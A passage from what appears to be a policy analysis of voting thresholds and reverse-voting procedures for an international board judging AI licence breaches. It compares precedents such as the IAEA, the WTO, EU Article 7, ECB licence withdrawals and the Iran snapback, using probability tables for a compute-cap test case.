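Blackstone was writing about criminal punishment, which was often death. If a finding only records a breach and leaves the consequence to a later decision, a false finding does limited damage, and the board can reverse it. A missed breach may be harder to undo, because the developer finishes training and someone may then copy the model. These are reasons to set the ratio well below his ten. If a finding revokes the licence at once, the argument for a higher threshold is stronger.

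The figures also assume that unaligned states vote as the evidence warrants. Suppose that fear of retaliation by the licensee's home state lowers their chance of voting yes to 0.6 when the breach is real and to 0.1 when it is not. A simple majority then catches 82% of breaches and wrongly finds 1.6% of compliant licensees in noncompliance. A two-thirds rule catches only 23% of breaches. The home state's threats already protect its licensee from a false finding, so the supermajority duplicates that protection.

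Whether the states judge independently matters even more. All six will read the same report from the secretariat, and if it is wrong, many of them will be wrong together. Suppose that they judge independently in half of all cases, and in the other half all six follow the report, which is right 80% of the time. Moving from a simple majority to two-thirds then lowers detection from 89% to 73%, but the rate of false findings falls only from 14.9% to 10.1%. A higher threshold guards against mistakes that states make separately but does little about mistakes they all share, which call for better evidence and a proper hearing.

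Whether a two-thirds threshold counts abstentions can decide the outcome of a vote. The IAEA Board's two findings of noncompliance against Iran received 22 yes votes to 1 no and 19 yes votes to 3 no. Both would have failed under a rule requiring two-thirds of all 35 members, which is 24 votes, but passed under a rule requiring two-thirds of those voting yes or no. An AI treaty that says only "two-thirds" would leave governments to argue over which rule applies during their first serious case.

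### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

The standard economic account of voting thresholds comes from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes a person choosing a voting rule before knowing what the group will vote on. The expected harm from decisions that others make against the person's wishes, which Buchanan and Tullock call external costs, falls as the required majority rises. It reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody would agree to be harmed. The expected time and effort of reaching agreement rise with the required majority. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

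Decision costs rise steeply near unanimity because of bargaining. When a group needs only some of its members, it can leave out anyone who asks too much for a vote. When it needs everyone, each member can hold out for large concessions. Buchanan and Tullock think bargaining costs might approach infinity in a large group, if they include the agreements that are never reached. In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that a rational person would always prefer unanimity if reaching decisions cost nothing.

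In the test case, unaligned states gain bargaining power quickly as the voting threshold rises. If eight votes are required, the rivals need three unaligned states and can choose among 20 trios, so no single state can demand much. If ten are required, they can choose among six groups of five, and if 11 are required, they need all six unaligned states. Any of the six could then ask for trade concessions, chips or a weaker text in return for a vote that should depend on meter readings. In 2005 the sponsors of the resolution on Iran dropped the immediate referral to the Security Council to satisfy hesitant members, although they needed only a simple majority. Under a rule close to unanimity, they would have had to concede more and negotiate for weeks longer.

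Buchanan and Tullock also explain why home states ask for vetoes. They expect people to demand near unanimity before a group may change existing property rights, because the possible loss is severe. If the voting rule doesn't give enough protection, a person may rationally prefer no collective decision at all. A government whose developer already holds valuable models and data centres is in the same position, and may prefer to stay out of a licensing treaty.

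The theory fits the board less well in another respect, because it assumes that people choose the voting rule without knowing which members will later form the deciding majority. The leading AI powers can already guess that their own developers will be the main defendants, while countries without an AI industry expect mainly to bear the harm from missed breaches. Each side will therefore favor a different threshold. They can come closest to the theory's assumption by settling the threshold before any licensee comes under suspicion.

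### Why unanimity can condemn more innocent licensees

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1998) shows that the highest available threshold is not always best for a compliant licensee when voters think strategically, although the binomial formulas suggest that it is. The paper studies juries, but its reasoning applies directly to the 11-vote rule, which requires the votes of all six unaligned states.

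Suppose that each of these states has its own reading of the evidence, which is right 80% of the time, and that a breach is as likely as not beforehand. Each state wants a finding only if it is at least 95% sure. If a state's own reading points to innocence, its vote changes the result only when the other five all vote yes, because the finding fails otherwise. If those five are following their own readings, then five readings point to a breach and one points to innocence. Each reading shifts the odds by a factor of four, because 0.8 is four times 0.2. The net shift is therefore 4⁴, which makes the odds of a breach 256 to 1, or a probability of 99.6%. This is above the 95% threshold, so the state should vote yes, against its own reading.

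Every other state can reason in the same way, and if they all did, their yes votes would carry no information. In the stable outcome, states whose reading points to a breach always vote yes. States whose reading points to innocence vote yes just often enough, here 19% of the time, that five yes votes from the others would leave them exactly 95% sure of a breach. Each state then votes yes with a probability of 0.838 if the breach is real and 0.352 if it is not. Raising each probability to the sixth power gives the chance that all six vote yes.

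| Rule and behaviour | Real breaches caught | Innocent licensees condemned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 votes, states follow their own readings | 65.5% | 0.16% |
| 11 votes, states follow their own readings | 26.2% | 0.006% |
| 11 votes, states vote strategically | 34.7% | 0.19% |

Under the 11-vote rule, strategic voting multiplies the risk to an innocent licensee by about 30 and makes the rule worse than two-thirds on both errors. The two-thirds rule does not create the same incentive to vote strategically here. Under that rule, a state's vote decides the outcome when four of the other five vote yes. If the state's own reading points to innocence, the odds are still 16 to 1 in favor of a breach, a probability of 94%. The state votes no because that is just below the 95% it requires.

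Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that as a jury grows, the chance of a mistake approaches zero under every voting rule except unanimity. Under unanimity, it stays above a fixed positive level no matter how many jurors there are.

Their model leaves out discussion and treats any failure to agree as an acquittal. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that real jurors talk to each other before they vote, and that a divided jury usually leads to a mistrial. With both features included, he argued, jurors often have no reason to vote against their own information, and unanimity does protect the innocent. A board of governments resembles Coughlan's model in that diplomats talk constantly, so an unaligned state could ask the others what they concluded. But a failed vote on the board is closer to an acquittal than to a mistrial, because the licence stays in force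 and, under rules like the IAEA's, the board could not easily return to the question for four months.

Laboratory evidence is mixed too. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three or six people that reached verdicts by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, groups made fewer mistaken convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

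Governments also have a reason to vote no that jurors lack. A state that votes against a powerful home state suffers for it whether or not its vote decides the outcome. This discourages the strategic yes votes that Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe, so the effect is probably weaker on a real board than in the table. It is still a reason to doubt that a higher threshold is always safer for the innocent, because a government that knows the rule is very strict has less reason to worry about its own yes vote.

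A vote count can also mislead if someone has pressured or bribed the judges. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that an honest panel and a captured one look most alike when they are unanimous. The best rule may then be to acquit when every judge votes to convict and to convict when a few dissent, as the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, is said to have done. No government would accept such a rule for AI licences, but the argument still applies to the six unaligned states. If all six vote yes, the evidence may be overwhelming, or a rival may have pressured them all or given them all the same intelligence. The four certain no votes from the home state's bloc do not help distinguish these cases, since those states would vote no either way.

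### A council on which the accused has a veto

The best-developed AI proposal with a veto comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks building superintelligence with current methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above one computing threshold and require approval for those above a lower one. A technical body would do the daily work under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

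All "proactive" decisions by the council need consensus, and each member can also veto decisions by the technical body. The draft does not take away a member's vote when that member is accused. If the United States accused China of a breach, China could therefore block the finding, and the United States could do the same if China accused it.

Under the dispute procedure, a state that suspects a breach notifies the accused state, the council and the head of the technical body. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council to rule. The council can then order more documents from the technical body and hold closed technical sessions. If it finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

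Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the treaty banning chemical weapons, which gives an accused state up to ten days to reply. They cut this to five days because digital developments spread fast, and they think even that may be too long. They hope that states will then wait for a ruling before acting on their own. But the deadlines bind only the state that has to answer. The draft sets no deadline for the council's ruling, and the IAEA's experience suggests that the delay would occur there. An accused member can prolong the council's discussion until the training run has finished, without using its veto.

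The consensus rule also applies to challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected sites. When a state requests one, the council must approve it by consensus, so any member could veto the search for evidence as well as the finding of noncompliance. Once the council approves, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and both the accuser and the accused must approve the team.

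This design mostly reflects the power of the United States and China, which lead in AI. No agreement would work without them, and Scher and colleagues expect each to insist on checking the other by its own means. They also argue that an agreement is easier to adjust when few states have to consent, and that a consensus rule protects it from short-term pressure to relax the limits. The draft allows other states to join the council later.

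The last of these reasons applies to changing the rules but not to judging breaches. Under consensus, the status quo continues unless everybody agrees to change it. A single veto can therefore block a proposal to raise the training limit, which favours caution, but it can also block a finding of breach, which favours the suspect by letting the training run continue.

The draft uses the safer default in one important place, the approval of training runs. Any run large enough to need monitoring must have written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and a veto by either stops the run. This covers runs that a state declares, so the consensus rule does the most damage in disputes over hidden runs and over what happened after approval. If monitoring shows worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause, but a council member could veto it. In an emergency, the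 body's head can tighten some limits for 30 days.

The draft would also help with the test case because it defines the disputed word. It says that a training run is any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Safety tests that only ran the model would not count, but any further training that used their results would. The remaining dispute would be whether the company had told the truth about its 0.4 × 10²⁷ operations. The council could settle that in days if the home state were, for example, a European country that neither member wished to protect. If the home state were the United States or China, no finding could pass without its consent. The same evidence would therefore lead to different results depending on the company's home state, which would show that the process is partial.

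The accuser could still respond if a finding were blocked. The technical body must give both powers all the information it receives, unfiltered, so each could reach its own conclusion. The draft also allows any member state with credible evidence of certain serious violations to take "Protective Actions", which may include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips or military strikes. These are meant as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency. The council reviews such an action and can condemn it, but a council member that carried it out could veto the condemnation.

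In a dispute between the two powers, the draft relies on each side's private judgment backed by force, and the council is mainly a place to talk. That may describe relations between nuclear-armed states realistically, and five days of mandatory explanation could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into an attack. But it leaves a poor choice between talk and force when the evidence is as ambiguous as in the test case. An accuser who is 75% sure that a run exceeded the cap needs a finding that has some consequence short of an air strike.

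A better argument for the veto is that states will not stay in a regime that gives them too little control. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a signatory is more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of its sovereignty, especially if other signatories have no technical means of halting its AI development. Finke wants the signatories to decide by agreement among themselves when to relax the limits or, if unanimity seems too unlikely, to name in advance a smaller group whose agreement would be enough. Such a group could also make findings of noncompliance, provided that the accused state and its closest allies cannot form a blocking minority within it.

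### Baruch's demand for punishment without a veto

The United States once took the opposite position. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities and license the rest. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), listed the offences for which the treaty should fix penalties in advance. One was running a dangerous project without a licence or in violation of one, which is very close to the breach in the test case.

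Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy and said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He wanted it mainly because there would be little time to debate a response. He estimated that a country that illegally seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner with secret preparation. *Atomic Energy Control*, a 1948 lecture printed in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, notes that Baruch's delegation added the ban on vetoes to the State Department scheme on which the plan was based.

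By the end of the year the proposal had expanded beyond punishment. It would have barred governments from using a veto to obstruct inspections or the control agency's work, and required a "swift and certain" process for determining violations, whether by judges or otherwise. The proposal would have protected every step that MIRI's draft exposes to a veto.

The Soviet Union would not give up its veto. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it abstained when the commission voted on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed by early 1947. A government that expects to lose most votes, as the Soviet Union did in the UN of 1946, has good reason to see a majority's judgment as that of its rivals. The home state in the test case could raise the same objection, since it has five committed opponents on the board.

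But the veto was probably not the only cause of the failure. The Soviet Union said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones days after Baruch's speech. The Americans wanted international control in place before they gave up any bombs, and neither side changed its position in six months. A collection of Soviet documents, University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. If so, they might have rejected even a plan that kept the veto.

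Baruch's demand also treated finding a breach and punishing it as one decision, but a treaty can separate them. He objected to a veto over punishment, and punishment is what a great power has most to fear. A treaty could let a majority find that a breach occurred while leaving the great powers a veto over the severest penalties. The accused state would still dislike the finding, but it would have less reason to leave the treaty over it. Other governments would have an official basis for acting on their own, for example by refusing to sell chips to the licensee.

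### The EU's Article 7 and the protection of allies

In the European Union, a member state accused of violating the Union's basic values, such as the rule of law, cannot vote on its own case. Article 7 of the founding treaty sets out three steps. With the European Parliament's consent, four-fifths of the other governments can find a clear risk of a serious breach. A finding that a serious and persistent breach exists requires unanimity among the other governments, though an abstention does not block it. After that finding, a qualified majority can suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote in the Council, where governments pass EU laws.

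The accused state cannot vote, which leaves 26 of the 27 members. A finding of risk needs 21 votes, so six governments can block it. A finding of an actual breach fails if a single government votes no, so the accused state needs only one ally to block it.

According to tportal's *Orban otišao, a pada i najteža mjera EU-a protiv Mađarske* (2026), the European Parliament started proceedings against Hungary in 2018 over the independence of its courts, corruption, media freedom and fundamental rights under Viktor Orbán's government. The European Commission had opened a similar case against Poland in December 2017 and closed it in 2024. While both cases were open, each government could have blocked a finding of breach against the other, and each had an obvious interest in doing so.

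More than eight years after the Hungarian case began, the governments have made no finding, not even of a risk. Orbán has since left office. The centre-right EPP Group in the Parliament, which includes Hungary's new governing party, argues in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that the country no longer violates EU values. In September 2026, Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026) reported that the Parliament seemed likely to agree, with a decision possible in early 2027. By December the Socialists were resisting, according to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026). If the case ends, it will be because Hungary's government changed, and the EU will still not have decided whether Hungary broke the rules.

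Unanimity cannot explain all of this delay, because the governments could have found a risk with a four-fifths majority and did not do that either. Many of them may have been reluctant to judge a partner whose vote they needed on other questions. Members of an AI board would be similarly reluctant if they depended on the licensee's home state for chips, models or defence.

The order of the EU's thresholds is itself a problem. Article 7 requires unanimity to establish a breach but not to impose the penalty, so an ally that wants to protect the accused state has to block the finding. The IMF requires larger majorities for harsher measures, which suits a licensing body better.

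If the test case used the EU's rule for an actual breach, only the home state would lose its vote, and any one of its three allies could block the finding alone. Barring the allies as well would require someone to decide who counts as an ally, and every government would contest that decision. It is simpler to let everyone except the accused state vote and to set the threshold so that no likely alliance can block a finding by itself. If a finding needed ten of the remaining 14 votes, five could block it, so the allies would need two unaligned states to join them. If it needed nine, six could block it, and the allies would need three. At nine votes the board would catch 90% of real breaches, as before, and the home state would have to persuade half of the states that judge on the evidence.

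## Findings that stand unless members vote them down

Every voting rule discussed so far requires the accusers to gather the votes. Under reverse voting, somebody outside the board's majority, such as a panel of experts or a single complaining state, makes the finding, and it takes effect unless enough members vote to reject it by a deadline. The licensee's supporters then have to gather the votes. Abstention, absence and deadlock, which protect the accused under ordinary voting, now let the finding stand.

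Four existing procedures work this way, though they differ in what they put into effect.

| Procedure | Who acts first | What stops it | Time allowed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection for chemical weapons | Any member state | Three-quarters of the Executive Council | 12 hours | Apparently never used |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling | A panel of trade experts | A consensus against it, or an appeal | 60 days | Members have never rejected a report |
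| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | Any party to the 2015 nuclear deal | A Security Council resolution | 30 days | Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025 |
| Withdrawal of a euro-area bank's licence | The European Central Bank's Supervisory Board | An objection by its Governing Council | Ten working days at most | Several withdrawals since 2016 |

### Challenge inspections

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand an inspection of any place in another member state. The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request meets the formal requirements and must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

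To stop the inspection, three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31, must agree within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused cannot vote. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, so the inspection goes ahead if nine of them do not vote to stop it. The Council can keep discussing the request after the 12 hours, but this may not delay the inspectors.

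The accused state must open the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country, and the inspectors can stay for 84 hours. The visit can take about nine days from notice to departure.

Reverse voting applies only to fact-finding. The Council then reviews the inspectors' report and decides, by a two-thirds majority of all its members, whether the state broke the treaty. It also considers whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection and, if so, whether the accuser should pay some of the cost.

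No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and none appears to have done so since. Governments suspected many violations in that time. Cuba, for example, accused the United States of breaking the treaty at Guantánamo Bay. After the Douma attack in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and that one of their targets was a questionable choice.

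Governments probably don't use their right to request an inspection because the one that asks takes the risk alone. It must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose its intelligence sources. If the inspectors find nothing, it is embarrassed, and the accused government can request an inspection in return. An AI secretariat that could start inspections itself would remove most of these deterrents.

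Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections among the ways to locate hidden AI chips, but their draft treaty requires both the United States and China to consent to each one. Under the chemical weapons rule, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes it down, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the treaty copied that rule with a council of two, nobody could vote to stop an inspection. Each power could inspect the other at will, so the treaty would need a serious penalty for abusive requests.

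### The World Trade Organization

Before 1995, governments adopted rulings in trade disputes by consensus, so the losing government could block a ruling against itself. The WTO reversed this rule. A panel, normally of three experts, hears the dispute and writes a report. Members must adopt it within 60 days unless they agree by consensus to reject it or one of the parties appeals. Since the winner would have to agree to the rejection, adoption is practically automatic. The same rule applies to Appellate Body reports and to a winner's request to retaliate against a government that does not comply.

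Nobody could win a vote to reject a panel's findings, so the WTO relied on appeals to correct panels' mistakes. The Appellate Body had seven members, three of whom heard each case. Governments appointed them by ordinary consensus, so any government could block an appointment. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments, complaining that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers, treated its own past rulings as binding and missed its 90-day deadline. The terms of two of the last three members ended in December 2019, leaving too few to hear a case, and the last member's term ended in November 2020.

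This disabled much of the system, because members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can stop the case by appealing to a body with no judges. In September 2020 a panel ruled against American tariffs on Chinese goods, and the United States appealed the next month. Indonesia appealed in December 2022, days after it lost a case over its restrictions on nickel exports. The European Union, China, Japan and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but neither the United States nor Indonesia has joined them.

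The American complaints had some basis, particularly on deadlines, and reverse consensus made them harder to settle. Governments had no realistic way to reject a ruling that many of them thought wrong, so the United States blocked the one step it could, the appointment of judges. An AI treaty could guard against this by keeping judges in office until their successors arrive, and by making a finding final if the appeal body has not ruled by a fixed date. It could also set a rejection threshold that members can realistically reach, so that an unhappy government has an alternative to disabling the appeal body.

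### Withdrawing a bank's licence

The closest match to revoking an AI licence is withdrawing a bank's licence in the euro area, which only the European Central Bank (ECB) can do. The national supervisor usually proposes the withdrawal, but the ECB can also start the process. The bank normally gets two weeks to comment. The ECB's Supervisory Board, made up mainly of national supervisors, then sends a draft decision to the Governing Council, which consists of the ECB's six executives and the governors of the national central banks. The ECB treats the draft as adopted unless the Governing Council objects within a set period of at most ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency. The Council must give written reasons for any objection.

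The EU treaties give the Governing Council the final say over the ECB's decisions, but governments wanted to keep bank supervision separate from the Council's main job of setting interest rates. Reverse voting solved this legal problem by letting the Council keep its authority without having to study every file. The Council seems to object very rarely, if at all.

Latvia's supervisor accused Trasta Komercbanka of serious breaches of banking rules and proposed that the ECB withdraw the bank's licence. The ECB received the proposal on 5 February 2016 and withdrew the licence on 3 March, 27 days later. That count excludes the time the Latvian supervisor had spent on the bank before making the proposal.

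The ECB took longer over Pilatus Bank in Malta. American authorities arrested its chairman in March 2018 on charges of evading sanctions on Iran. The Maltese supervisor proposed withdrawing the bank's licence at the end of June, and the ECB did so in early November. The American case against the chairman later collapsed. The ECB's reasoning still held, because it had relied on the harm that the charges did to his reputation and the bank's business, not on his guilt. But the case shows how much depends on what the body making the first finding has to prove. If an AI licence required its holder to keep the confidence of regulators, a developer could lose it over an accusation that turned out to be false.

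Neither bank could deny the supervisors access to its books, and neither Latvia nor Malta could ignore an ECB decision without breaking EU law. The cases are good evidence that reverse voting is fast, but weak evidence of how a powerful state would react.

The EU also uses reverse voting for fines on governments that run excessive deficits, and the states involved are larger. Since 2011 a fine that the European Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it within ten days. In 2016 governments agreed that Spain and Portugal had done too little about their deficits, but the Commission then recommended cancelling their fines. The same year its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said the Commission had been lenient about France's deficit because it was France. Because governments could no longer easily block a fine, they had more reason to press the Commission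 not to propose one. An AI secretariat whose findings stood by default would face the same pressure from home states, in private and before any vote.

### Restoring UN sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the nuclear deal between Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States) and lifted the sanctions in six earlier resolutions. It also set out a way to bring them back, known as "snapback". Any party to the deal could notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the Council adopted such a resolution, the old sanctions would return after the thirtieth day.

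The drafters avoided a Russian or Chinese veto by having the Council vote on whether to continue Iran's sanctions relief, instead of whether to impose sanctions. Either resolution would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia or China could have blocked a resolution to impose sanctions. They would want a resolution continuing the relief to pass, but Britain, France or the United States could each veto it. A permanent member that complained about Iran could therefore decide the case by itself.

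Nobody had to establish that Iran had broken the deal. The Council promised only to take into account the views of the states involved and any opinion from an advisory board. In 2025 Britain's representative said that a party's notification of what it believes "is all that is required", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

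The United States tried the procedure first, in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that the resolution still named it as a party. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed, and the president did not call a vote. Washington declared in September 2020 that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government acted on this, and the next American administration withdrew the claim. If the notification had been valid, the Council's inaction would have restored the sanctions, but the reverse voting rule did not settle who could decide whether the notification was valid.

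Britain, France and Germany had not left the deal, and they notified the Council on 28 August 2025. Security Council Report, which tracks the Council's work, sets out their grounds in *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the "Snapback" of UN Sanctions* (2025). Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, was running thousands of advanced centrifuges, and had cut back inspections. The three had offered to extend the deal if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but they said Iran had not taken up the offer. They also faced a deadline, because the power to restore sanctions would lapse with the resolution on 18 October.

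On 19 September the Council voted on continuing the sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same vote. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, 30 days after the notification. The IAEA's Board of Governors took 15 months to refer Iran to the Council after finding it in noncompliance.

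### A dispute over whether it happened

The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* quotes Russia's representative as telling the Council after the second vote, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". China, Iran and Russia had already declared the notification void on 2 September. They argued that the three European governments had sided with the United States after it left the deal, kept national sanctions they had promised to lift, and skipped the deal's own remedies.

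The Europeans have the better case on the resolution's text. It puts no condition on the complaining party's own conduct, and it only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's dispute procedure. Russia and China also voted for the resolution in 2015. But their objection has some legal basis, because the International Court of Justice held in 1971 that a party that does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship. The objection also has political force, because the United States left the deal in 2018 while inspectors were still verifying Iran's compliance, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

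They mainly disputed the three governments' standing to complain, while the uranium figures came largely from the IAEA. Iran denies any breach, but the accusation rested on real evidence. The procedure would have restored the sanctions even if the governments had made the accusation up.

By 2026 the sanctions were formally in force, but Russia and China were obstructing efforts to monitor them. The restored resolutions provide for a committee of Council members and a panel of experts to monitor how governments apply the sanctions. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), Russia and China deny that either body exists. In April they rejected the candidates for the panel and opposed an American request to update the sanctions list.

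The committee needs consensus for nearly everything it does. In March the United States, then the Council's president, put forward a draft report on the committee's work under the UN's "no objection procedure", which gave members until 9 March to object (Security Council Report, 2026). Silence lets a text through under this procedure, as it does in reverse voting, but a single objection stops it, and Russia and China objected. They could not stop the Council from meeting on the subject, because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. The Council adopted the agenda on 12 March by 11 votes to 2.

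The dispute then delayed unrelated work. Council members agree on all committee chairs as one package, and Russia and China refused any package that included the Iran committee. By July 2026 no committee had a chair, the longest such gap since at least 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Successive Council presidents did only the urgent work, and the group on children in armed conflict had a backlog of seven country reports. Colombia proposed appointing the Iran committee's chair separately. France, Britain and the United States accepted this as a concession, but Russia and China objected because the plan required the committee to meet.

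The panel's one-year mandate was due to run out on 26 September, a year after the sanctions returned. The committee has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* explains, but the panel needed a new, ordinary resolution to continue. Russia and China vetoed that resolution on 17 September, although 11 Council members voted in favour. The panel had never had any members. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that France was considering a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one that several governments set up after Russia ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024.

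The Europeans' next move also gave Iran an argument. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, reports that Iran's foreign ministry asked why Western governments needed the IAEA to refer the case again that month if the earlier resolutions were already back in force.

### The test case under reverse voting

In the test case, suppose the secretariat finds that the company exceeded the cap, and the finding stands unless a fixed number of board members vote to reject it. Nine votes are again certain, now with four to reject and five to uphold. Each of the six unaligned states still judges correctly 80% of the time. If rejection needs ten votes, all six must vote to reject. They do this in 0.2⁶, or 0.006%, of cases when the finding is correct, so a correct finding survives 99.99% of the time. When the finding is mistaken, they do it in 0.8⁶, or 26%, of cases, so a mistaken finding survives 74%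 of the time.

| Votes needed to reject | Unaligned states needed to reject | Correct findings that survive | Mistaken findings that survive | Votes that are enough to save a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 98.3% | 9.9% | 8 |
| 9 | 5 | 99.8% | 34.5% | 7 |
| 10 | 6 | 99.99% | 73.8% | 6 |
| 11 or more | Impossible | 100% | 100% | 5 |

The top row matches the result for a simple majority under ordinary voting. If all 15 states vote, eight votes to reject leave at most seven to uphold, so it doesn't matter whether the board votes to make the finding or to reject it. At higher thresholds, reversing the vote has the same effect as lowering the number of votes needed for a finding. When rejection takes ten votes, six can save the finding, so the rivals need only one unaligned state to join them. When it takes 11, the rivals can save it alone. The WTO's reverse consensus and the chemical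 weapons treaty's three-quarters rule would both fall in the bottom row.

With a threshold of ten, the board corrects only about a quarter of the mistakes that reach it, so the result depends almost entirely on who makes the first finding. The next table compares a secretariat that judges correctly 95% of the time, one that judges correctly 80% of the time, and a rival state that always accuses.

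| First finder | Breaches caught (10 to reject) | Innocent licensees condemned (10 to reject) | Breaches caught (8 to reject) | Innocent licensees condemned (8 to reject) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat, 95% accurate | 95.0% | 3.7% | 93.4% | 0.5% |
| Secretariat, 80% accurate | 80.0% | 14.8% | 78.6% | 2.0% |
| Rival that always accuses | 99.99% | 73.8% | 98.3% | 9.9% |

A single state should therefore not be able to make findings when rejecting them takes many votes, though it could reasonably be able to demand an inspection. The board corrects even fewer mistakes if governments do not judge independently. If the six unaligned states follow the secretariat in half of all cases, a mistaken finding stands 87% of the time when rejection takes ten votes, and 55% of the time when it takes eight.

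A reversed simple majority starts to matter when states abstain. Suppose that both versions require eight of all 15 members.

| Unaligned states: uphold, reject, abstain | Total vote | Board must vote to make the finding | Board must vote to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 6 | 5–4 | No finding | Finding stands |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6–6 | No finding | Finding stands |
| 0, 3, 3 | 5–7 | No finding | Finding stands |
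| 3, 3, 0 | 8–7 | Finding | Finding stands |
| 2, 4, 0 | 7–8 | No finding | Finding rejected |

Requiring a simple majority to reject a finding, rather than to adopt it, changes the outcome only in a tie if the majority is of votes cast. If the majority is of all members, the change can make a large difference. Suppose that each unaligned state abstains half the time, perhaps because it fears the home state, and otherwise votes on the evidence. When a majority is needed to adopt a finding, the board adopts 46% of correct findings and 1.6% of mistaken ones. When a majority is needed to reject one, 99.9% of correct findings and 82% of mistaken ones stand.

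Reverse voting is worthwhile only if the secretariat rarely makes mistakes. If the secretariat is 95% accurate, reverse voting would catch 95% of breaches and condemn about 4% of innocent licensees, while the ordinary rule would catch 43% and condemn fewer than 0.1%. Reverse voting also lets timid governments avoid voting against a powerful home state, since a finding stands if they stay silent.

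The secretariat would gain the power to decide what the licence means as well as what the facts are. In the earlier example, where the board split over two questions, eight of the 15 governments thought that safety testing did not count towards the cap. If the secretariat ruled that it did, and rejecting the ruling took ten votes, the ruling would stand even though most members disagreed with it. A home state could fairly call that illegitimate, which is another reason to let the secretariat decide only the facts.

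### What the losing side can still block

In the Iran case, reverse voting overcame the veto by changing the law within 30 days despite opposition from Russia and China, two permanent members. But it gave them no reason to help carry out the result, and they still had a say over reports, appointments and mandates. The United States used a similar tactic at the WTO when it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body. In both cases, great powers that could no longer stop a decision obstructed the people responsible for applying or checking it.

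An AI treaty can close some of these gaps by setting a default for every later step too. Inspectors could stay in office until their successors are appointed, last year's budget could continue if members fail to agree on a new one, and committee chairs could rotate. Security Council Report suggests assigning the chairs of the Council's committees by alphabetical order, regional rotation or random draw, though it notes that some members may not like a system that leaves them no choice.

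A finding that stands by default cannot give access to a data centre that the home state has closed off. The restored sanctions on Iran have effect mainly where governments accept that they have been restored, and the EU has reinstated its own economic restrictions separately. The effect of a finding against an AI licensee would similarly depend on who accepted it. If the home state made its own chips, the finding might change little beyond the company's reputation.

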